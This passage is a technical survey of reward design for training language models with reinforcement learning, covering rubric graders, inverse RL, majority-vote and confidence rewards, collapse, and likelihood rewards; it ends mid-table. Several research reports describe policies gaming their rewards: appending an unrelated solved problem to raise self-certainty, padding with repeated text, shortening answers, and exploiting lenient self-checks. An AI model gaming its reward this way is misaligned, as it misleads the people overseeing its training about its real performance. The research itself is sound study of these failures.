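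Ordinary language models are not reliably good at writing grading criteria. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without criteria and 75.9% with criteria it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The same selection raised the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, from 59.1% to 68.0%.

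They therefore trained the grader for open-ended work to write better criteria, using data that label the best of several responses. In the first stage, a model graded each set of responses several times, and the grader learned from the attempts that agreed with the label. The second stage used GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the grader gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. For a single response, the score had to match its label exactly.

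DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four grading benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that did not write criteria. Grading the same responses several times and adding up the scores improves accuracy further, because each attempt can use different criteria. If three attempts give one response scores of 7, 6 and 8 and another 7, 7 and 5, the responses tie on the first attempt, but their totals are 21 and 19. With 32 attempts, the average rose to 71.0%, and to 72.8% when a second model filtered out doubtful attempts. GPT-4o scored 71.3% with a single attempt. Running 32 attempts for every group of responses would take a lot of compute during training.

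The grader does worse on questions with definite answers, which it has to judge without a reference answer. On a benchmark of such questions, it scored 59.8%, while a conventional reward model that the team trained on comparable data scored 66.7%. Liu and colleagues left training a policy with the grader to future work, so they did not test whether a policy would learn to reason from its scores.

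### Learning the reward from expert answers

Some fields have plenty of good answers, such as published poems or highly rated Stack Exchange answers, but no agreed criteria for grading new ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a grader from such examples alone. Its method, RARO, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

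One language model is trained as both a policy and a critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer and an expert's answer to the same question, unlabeled, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. Both roles improve together, so the policy has to write answers that are increasingly hard to tell from an expert's.

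In the mathematical tasks, declaring a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. If the critic has only a 52% chance of being right, a verdict gives it an average reward of 0.52, so it does better by declaring a tie. Without this option, the critic could only guess when the policy is as good as the expert, and its guesses would add noise to the policy's reward. In one run, the critic settled into declaring a tie about 70% of the time.

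Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the model's poems with published ones, and the score is the share of comparisons the model won. The likelihood reward is the better of two versions for each task.

| Task and model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Likelihood reward | RARO | Exact check |
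|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO scores within a few points of the exact check on Countdown but almost nine points below it on DeepMath, so an exact check is still the better choice when one exists. The poetry result is more interesting because poetry has no such check, though the result depends on GPT-5's judgment.

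The likelihood rewards may do worse here than they need to. One of the two versions gave the same reward to every reference answer with a log-probability below −10, which would include almost any poem. On Countdown, the untrained model solved only 2% of the puzzles, so its probabilities likely contained little information about which reasoning was useful.

Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with an exact check on Countdown, and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its verdicts are useful. Training on poetry was unstable, with the rewards of both the policy and the critic rising and falling. Cai and colleagues also had to store the policy's old answers and draw half of the critic's training examples from them. Without these, the policy returned to tricks that the critic no longer detected.

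RARO's examples also took work to prepare. The poems came from a collection of about 40,000, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also wrote the expert solutions for Countdown, and the team discarded the puzzles it failed to solve, so even this dataset involved checking answers.

### What people still have to supply

Each of these graders depends on material that people or stronger models must provide. The two verifiers need a reference answer for every question and a larger model's judgments as training data. Rubrics need a capable model to write them, and they work better when that model has a reference answer. DeepSeek-GRM needs labels that mark the best response, and RARO needs expert answers. All of them also need questions, and a poor question can make the reward unreliable even when the grader is good.

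*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this last problem. A request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any rubric to list, so the criteria tend to be vague and judges apply them inconsistently. One user asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". When a language model simply made the question more specific, the new version asked for the upper limit in a named 2018 medical guideline. The rubric then required responses to give the exact figure and explicitly cite the guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so the policy could learn nothing from them.

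To fix this, they rewrite the question and the rubric together. Four strong models answer the original question, and the program extracts the main points from their answers. A language model then picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario where only those points can be the core of a correct answer. In the new testosterone question, a sports doctor reviews a powerlifter whose level is unusually high. The criteria include ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. This time 10 of the 13 criteria separated the four responses.

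A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's response with one from the policy and looking for what the policy left out. Zhang and colleagues also keep only the questions on which the starting policy meets between 20% and 50% of the criteria. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten questions and tested it on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of responses.

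| Training | Arena-Hard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Questions narrowed without the main points | 73.6 |
| Full method | 76.5 |
| Full method without the pass-rate filter | 69.7 |
| Full method with rubrics from the strong response alone | 71.1 |

Training with rubrics on the original questions made the model worse, which supports the claim that vague questions make poor rewards. But better questions were not enough by themselves. Removing the comparison with the policy's own response eliminated nearly all of the full method's gain, and removing the filter left the model scoring below where it started. The full method also raised the average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning from 56.4% to 62.7%, but it lowered the score for following strict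 formatting instructions from 84.0% to 82.3%. Each result comes from a single run.

Narrowing a question also changes it. The man asked about safe levels, not about how to investigate an athlete, and a policy trained on the investigation question gets no direct practice at answering his. The rewritten questions work well as reasoning exercises, but it is less clear that they teach a model to handle the vague requests people actually send.

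The wording of each criterion also matters. A judge has to work out what is accurate if the criterion is "gives a scientifically accurate explanation", but not if it is "explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding". Zhang and colleagues measured how well several judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 and found an average kappa of 0.72 on specific criteria like the latter and 0.61 on general ones, though they had only 59 general criteria.

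Human annotators also checked 100 of the judges' decisions. Sonnet 4 agreed with them on 86, and in 13 of its 14 errors it rejected a response that met the criterion. Qwen3-235B, the judge that supplied the training rewards, agreed on 83, and in 16 of its 17 errors it accepted a response that did not meet the criterion. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have biased them towards agreeing. Even so, two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistake, and a policy trained with the lenient one will earn rewards for criteria it has not met.

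## Rewarding the model's own agreement and confidence

A developer may have no reference answers, expert examples or stronger model for a new set of competition problems or a question at the edge of a specialised field. Label-free rewards need only the questions. They are based on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be correct if the policy reaches it repeatedly or with confidence.

A good argument for rewarding agreement is that mistakes in a derivation tend to lead to many different wrong answers, while sound derivations all lead to the same right one. The argument fails when the mistakes are not independent. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most common answer to a hard problem may reflect a bias that most of the responses share.

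### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned a majority vote into a reward. The policy samples $N$ responses to a question, with final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$. The program finds the most common answer, $\hat{a}$, and treats it as if it were the reference answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}, \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}\{a_i = \hat{a}\}$$

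The winning answer is usually called the "majority" answer, though it often has far less than half the votes. The rest of the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues used 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. They trained on each benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested on the same questions. This is unusual, but it's a fair test if the goal is to solve those particular questions.

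In this 2025 experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA-Diamond score fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, while a Mistral model that had almost never solved an AIME problem before training solved none afterward. On MATH-500, accuracy rose almost as fast as in a run that used the correct answers.

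Part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers or put them in the right form, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, a pattern that weak mathematics alone is unlikely to explain. Its responses to the easy problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easy problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens.

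But the policy also did more than learn to give its original majority answer every time. He and colleagues report that voting over 1,024 answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8%, while single answers from the trained model averaged 68.1%. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.)

### How a wrong vote can still give right rewards

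Early in the AIME run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those based on the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight responses give 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 10, 15 and 12. The vote picks 7, the most common answer, so the two responses that gave 7 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the one that gave 12 wrongly gets 0. The other five correctly get 0 because they match neither 7 nor 12.

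When the vote is wrong, the only responses that get the wrong reward are those that gave the winning answer and those that gave the correct one. On hard problems both groups can be small (the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average), so most rewards can still be correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it a main reason their method works on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

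This explains the 92% reward accuracy better than it explains why the model improved. The untrained model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught it nothing. In the example, the update still favours the wrong answer, because GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of 1.73 and every other response, including the correct one, −0.58. The improvement more plausibly comes from the 37% of problems where the vote was right, if what the policy learns on those carries over to the rest. As the policy improves, the votes can improve too, because they come from the current policy. The majority answer did become more accurate during training on AMC, though on AIME its accuracy rarely exceeded 50%.

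### Rewarding confidence

Voting works only if a program can tell which answers agree, so it is of little use for essays or proofs. Confidence rewards don't compare answers at all. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, present a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty. At each token of a response $y$, it measures how far the policy's distribution over the next token is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ the same probability:

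$$r_{\text{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\; \pi_\theta(v \mid p, y_{<t})\big)$$

Other researchers reward low entropy. Entropy is highest when the policy considers all tokens equally likely and zero when it is certain of one, so the reward is its negative average:

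$$r_{\text{ent}}(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_\theta(v \mid p, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid p, y_{<t})$$

The two can disagree. Take a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | −0.79 |

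Negative entropy is higher in the second row, where the policy assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Self-certainty is higher in the third row, where the policy assigns almost no probability to two tokens and splits the rest fairly evenly between the others. Rewarding self-certainty therefore pushes the policy less strongly toward a single continuation.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The table compares Intuitor with GRPO runs that used the correct answers or a majority vote. The last two columns show programming benchmarks, which none of these runs trained on. Scores are percentages.

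| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding self-certainty came within a few points. On programming, self-certainty did best. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to scoring the whole response rather than only the final answer, which they think encourages the policy to explain its steps before writing code. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had been producing repetitive nonsense in the chat format, so learning to respond properly must account for much of the gain.

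Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the policy could exploit the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the policy began after about 100 updates to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score. Responses grew longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy computed the score, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation. In the same setup, runs with an entropy reward or random rewards collapsed.

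### What repeated voting does to one problem

He and colleagues examined where this kind of training leads if it continues. Call the current policy $\pi_k$, and suppose that training holds the majority reward fixed and fully optimises it, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_k$. For one question, the new policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}$$

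subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so $r(y) - \beta \log[\pi(y)/\pi_k(y)]$ must be the same for every response. Solving for the new policy gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A response with the majority answer has $r = 1$, so its weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while the weights of the others stay the same. If $m$ is the total probability of the majority answer before the update and $m'$ is its probability afterwards, the odds change by that factor:

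$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{m}{1-m}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67. The update multiplies the odds by 2.72 to give 1.81, which is a share of 64%. The next two updates raise the share to 83% and then 93%. The increase is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

In practice, training moves the policy only a small step towards this optimum before the next vote. The majority answer's probability still converges to 1, as He and colleagues prove, if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum. Near the end, every update multiplies the total probability of the other answers, $1-m$, by at most about $1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. In the limit, the policy produces only responses that end in its original majority answer, in the same proportions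 as before training. This concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured is called sharpening.

They checked the prediction by training on single problems with 1,024 responses per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share of responses rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The other three problems behaved similarly, and the majority answer never changed.

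The theorem depends heavily on the first assumption, which fits a policy trained on one problem but rules out the improvement in majority votes that Zuo and colleagues observed when training on many problems together. The full proof also covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch an extension to rewards based on entropy or probability, but it does not cover self-certainty. Most of their longer runs had no KL penalty, so the theorem's $\beta$ does not correspond to any setting in those runs.

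### Longer runs with five rewards

For training on many problems, the experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training with majority-vote answers matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the share of responses that agreed with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell.

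He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question to see whether better settings would prevent collapse. With majority voting, a mini-batch of one question caused collapse within 20 steps, apparently because the policy had already changed by the time the program applied many of the rewards. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Sampling more responses makes the vote more reliable, but it also led to earlier collapse. Runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

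They compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and tuned each one separately. The rewards failed in three different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
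| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. Every extra token lowers a product of probabilities, so the policy can raise the product by writing less. Averaging over the response's length removes this bias, but the policy can raise the average by padding the response with phrases it has already written, because repeated text is easy to predict.

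He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all these rewards. Their evidence is weakest for self-certainty, which stayed stable at every number of responses they tried. It was also the only reward for which a KL penalty seemed to prevent collapse. This partly supports Zhao et al., who used such a penalty, but the stable runs brought little improvement.

To find out what the early gains consisted of, He and colleagues trained separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The policy's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the policy only became more confident in its existing answer, whether or not it was correct.

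Sharpening a policy on one problem can still help it solve another. In one experiment, the policy was trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These two had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the policy was already close to solving them. The result therefore doesn't show that sharpening can teach a policy something it has no tendency to do.

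The number of training steps before a model collapses could help a developer decide which model to train. He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. The models that lasted longest also gained the most from ordinary training with correct answers. The test needs no reference answers and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models in the ordinary way. However, seven models from three families are a small sample.

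### Why small sets of problems are safer

TTRL was designed to adapt a model to a small set of test questions, and results from He and colleagues support this use of label-free rewards. In their 600-step runs on subsets of DAPO-17k, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised scores on those problems and on AIME 2024, and the scores did not fall later. In an extreme case, the policy improved on both benchmarks even though nearly all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong.

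He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the policy trained on 512. But their theorem treats each problem separately, so it gives no reason why the number of problems should matter.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers one. All problems share the model's parameters, and some parameters push every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Ding's simplified model has $N$ yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of "yes" on problem $i$ are

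$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Training on one problem moves $u_i$ only when that problem comes up, but it moves $v$ at every step. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, while $v$ can change as fast as before.

Suppose half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no". Their effects on $v$ cancel out, except for small random imbalances. If one of these nudges $v$ towards "yes", the problems leaning that way exert a stronger push and the others a weaker one, so the nudge grows. With three responses per vote, this happens while the probability of "yes" on the problems is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the policy is more certain than that, the nudge dies away. Collapse therefore depends on whether the problems settle before the shared preference takes over.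 Ding derives the critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $a$ is how far the log-odds start from zero. $F(a)$ is the average push that voting gives a problem at that point, and $F^*$ is the largest push it can give.

In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below that number, but above it the policy gave every problem the same answer, so the majority reward approached 1 and accuracy fell to 50%. The resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$ by hand, and other values gave critical numbers from 60 to 5,750.

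Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added such a parameter back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, but Ding has not tested it in a pretrained language model. Even in the small network, predictions made before training about whether it would collapse were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

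Rewarding the policy for keeping its answers varied across problems worked as a remedy in the simplified model but not in the Transformer. There, it kept "yes" and "no" in balance, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned a rule unrelated to the task.

### Adding a check from outside

Some researchers still use the majority vote but rely on it less. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong, which rules out options without committing the policy to one. This method still relies on the policy's own answers, so it can't detect an error that nearly all the responses share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the vote with an external tool, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining support with each round.

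*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote among the policy's answers, as in TTRL, and checks the winner with the proof checker Lean. It translates the question and the winning answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Because it checks only the winner, it needs one verification per question, however many different answers the policy gives.

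If the proof fails, giving every response a reward of 0 would leave the policy unchanged, so JURY-RL penalises the majority answer and gives higher rewards to the more popular of the remaining answers. Suppose four of eight responses say 7, two say 12, one says 5 and one says 9. With the penalty strength set to 1, each 7 gets −0.25, each 12 gets 0.33, and the 5 and the 9 get 0.17 each. These rewards add up to zero, and the penalty grows with the size of the unproved majority.

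Chen and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They report about the same pass@1 as training with correct answers, higher pass@k, and more stable training than with other label-free rewards. But a proof can fail even when the answer is right, because the translation may be faulty or the proof too hard to find, and the method then penalises a correct majority answer. It can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a system of this kind, which translates answers and then proves them, in which 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. The approach is also limited to questions that can be expressed in Lean.

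A policy can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tried this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After writing an expression, the policy answers a second prompt that asks whether the expression uses the right numbers and equals the target. Using this answer as the reward worked much better than using trajectory-level entropy. The reward's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own lenient checks, but then recovered while the number of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base model learned with only one.

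## Short answers and long answers: does one likelihood reward serve both?

The reference answer in a likelihood reward can be a single number or a long proof, and researchers disagree about whether one formula suits both. Zhou and colleagues reward the plain probability of the reference answer. They suspect that log-probability methods encourage bad reasoning by training the policy to write the reference answer, "6", even after a chain of thought that arrives at 7. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards on short and long answers and concluded that only the log-probability performs well on both.

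### What the logarithm changes

Suppose a reference proof has 200 tokens, and after some chain of thought the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.8. The whole proof then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A better chain that raises each token to 0.81 makes the proof twelve times as likely, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but if the reward is the probability, the difference is still far too small to move the policy. If the reward is the log-probability, the two chains receive −44.6 and −42.1, and a difference of 2.5 is easily large enough. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify the tiny differences in probability if implementations didn't add a small constant to the standard deviation. That constant is much larger than 10⁻¹⁹, so the advantages stay near zero.

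The logarithm also changes how much each question counts. If $p$ is the policy's probability of answering a question correctly, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

A question that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. *RL2ML* (2026) derives the sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1, so *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) calls its objective a first-order approximation. That paper applies the logarithm to binary rewards and reports better results than existing methods on every model and task it tested, so the case for the logarithm doesn't rest on long answers alone. But the method needs a verifier to recognise correct responses, and the policy learns nothing from a question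 when none of its sampled responses is correct.

### Comparing the rewards on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They compared seven methods: supervised fine-tuning without a chain of thought, a binary reward, and five likelihood rewards. The likelihood rewards were the probability, the mean token probability (as in RLPR), the log-probability, the log-probability divided by the answer's length, and JEPO, which combines the probabilities from a group of chains.

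The table gives results for four of the rewards with 32 responses per question, averaged over two runs. Success rates are percentages, and lower perplexity is better.

| Model and data | Measure | Binary | Log-probability | Probability | Mean token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy success | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 44.0 |
| | Sampled success | 41.4 | 34.7 | 41.4 | 38.4 |
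| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy success | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| | Sampled success | 55.4 | 44.2 | 53.3 | 47.3 |
| | Perplexity | 8.3 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Greedy success | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| | Sampled success | 28.5 | 18.0 | 28.5 | 21.7 |
| | Perplexity | 16.9 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Greedy success | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
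| | Sampled success | 38.6 | 25.8 | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| | Perplexity | 34.9 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 2.3 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards do about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beats the binary one in this setup, but for Qwen on DeepScaleR the log-probability reward scores slightly lower, by less than the uncertainty of the runs. With only four responses per question, the binary reward beat the log-probability reward in three of the four settings. The binary reward was also a weak baseline. Both it and the tests required an exact match with the reference string, which probably favours methods that train directly on that string.

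A policy trained on the log-probability reward scores 9 to 14 points lower when it samples its answers at a temperature of 1 than when it uses greedy decoding. To see why, suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, the right answer is 12 in 60% of cases and 13 in the other 40%. A policy trained on plain probability does best by always answering 12. Under the log-probability reward, that policy would get minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, whenever the right answer was 13, so the best policy answers 12 with a probability of 0.6 and 13 with a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks 12 from either policy and is right 60% of the time, but sampling from the second policy is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

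The same spreading of probability explains the low perplexities. A policy trained with the log-probability reward is seldom confident in a wrong answer, whereas binary training raised Qwen's perplexity on DeepScaleR from 13.1 to 34.9. The log-probability reward also achieved lower perplexity than supervised fine-tuning in all four settings, so on short answers the chain of thought does help the policy predict the answer. The log-probability reward is the better choice when the model's probabilities need to reflect its chance of being right, but it gives lower accuracy when answers are sampled at full temperature.

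### On long answers, the reasoning disappears

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 theorems with proofs from the NuminaMath collection and about 50,000 general instructions with responses from the Alpaca dataset. No program can grade such answers, so they measured the perplexity of held-out reference answers. They did not grade any proofs written by the trained models. The results for Llama were as follows.

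| Method | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: chain length in tokens | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: chain length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

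As expected from the arithmetic, the policy learned nothing about proofs from the plain-probability reward. On Alpaca, this reward made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning, but the chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about five of which are formatting, so almost no reasoning remained. The gradient of a log-probability reward includes a supervised term for the reference answer, and only this term remains once the chain is gone. The reward therefore works on long answers mainly by turning into supervised fine-tuning.

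The mean token probability did nearly as well as the log-probability on long answers, and with greedy decoding it did better in three of the four mathematics settings. Its main weakness is perplexity on short answers, which was worse than with supervised fine-tuning in three settings. So the claim that only the log-probability works everywhere depends heavily on how much perplexity matters for short answers.

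To find out why the chains shrank, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 questions. Among chains for the same proof question, longer ones tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. RLOO compares chains only within a question, so early updates favour short ones. The correlation is slightly positive when chains from all the questions are pooled, which hides this effect. The pattern within questions was the same on MATH under the log-probability reward. Chains there also shortened at first, but then grew back. When the reward on MATH was plain probability, the correlation within questions was slightly positive and the chains didn't shrink.

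They tried three remedies. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for each token by which a chain fell short of a threshold, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens, both kept the chains long but made the reference answers less likely. The third remedy was a warm start. The untrained model predicted a reference answer better directly after the question than after its own chain, so they first fine-tuned it to write reference answers after ready-made chains. In later training, the chains settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning with the same compute.

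Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that long chains may need more training, because it is harder to tell which tokens helped in a long chain than in a short one. But then the length penalty should have helped, and it's unclear why plain probability caused no such dip on MATH. The second is that a long answer may give the model enough tokens to reason internally while it writes, so a separate chain adds little.

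Another, simpler possibility is that a proof already contains its own working. When the program scores it, all the earlier steps are in the policy's context as it predicts each token. Most tokens follow from grammar or the previous line, and only a few depend on an idea that a chain of thought could have supplied, so those few are diluted in the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which deals with reference answers of hundreds of tokens, addresses this by looking for the tokens that reflect the reasoning and building the reward around them.

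Long reasoning chains can make a likelihood reward less informative, even when the answers are short. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, measured the probability of the reference answer after chains of different lengths on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As chains grew longer, those ending in right and wrong answers earned increasingly similar rewards, and the variance within each group fell. Their theoretical argument assumes that the differences specific to each chain fade with length, which is most of its conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

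Their remedy, RLCPR, selects questions less likely to produce near-identical rewards, and penalises needlessly long chains when the rewards do cluster. It beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points. RLCPR would not help with proofs, where the chains are already too short, but it suggests one reason why forcing the policy to write long chains helped so little.

### JEPO and longer training

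Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, got a better result on proofs. Their method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), tightens the lower bound behind the log-probability reward by averaging the probabilities from $n$ chains before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \ldots, z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z_i)\right]$$

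A chain's advantage is this logarithm for the whole group minus its value without that chain. The table compares the methods on four chains, which assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 to the reference answer. The last three rows show each chain's share of the supervised term for the reference answer.

| | Chain at 0.6 | Chain at 0.1 | Each chain at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
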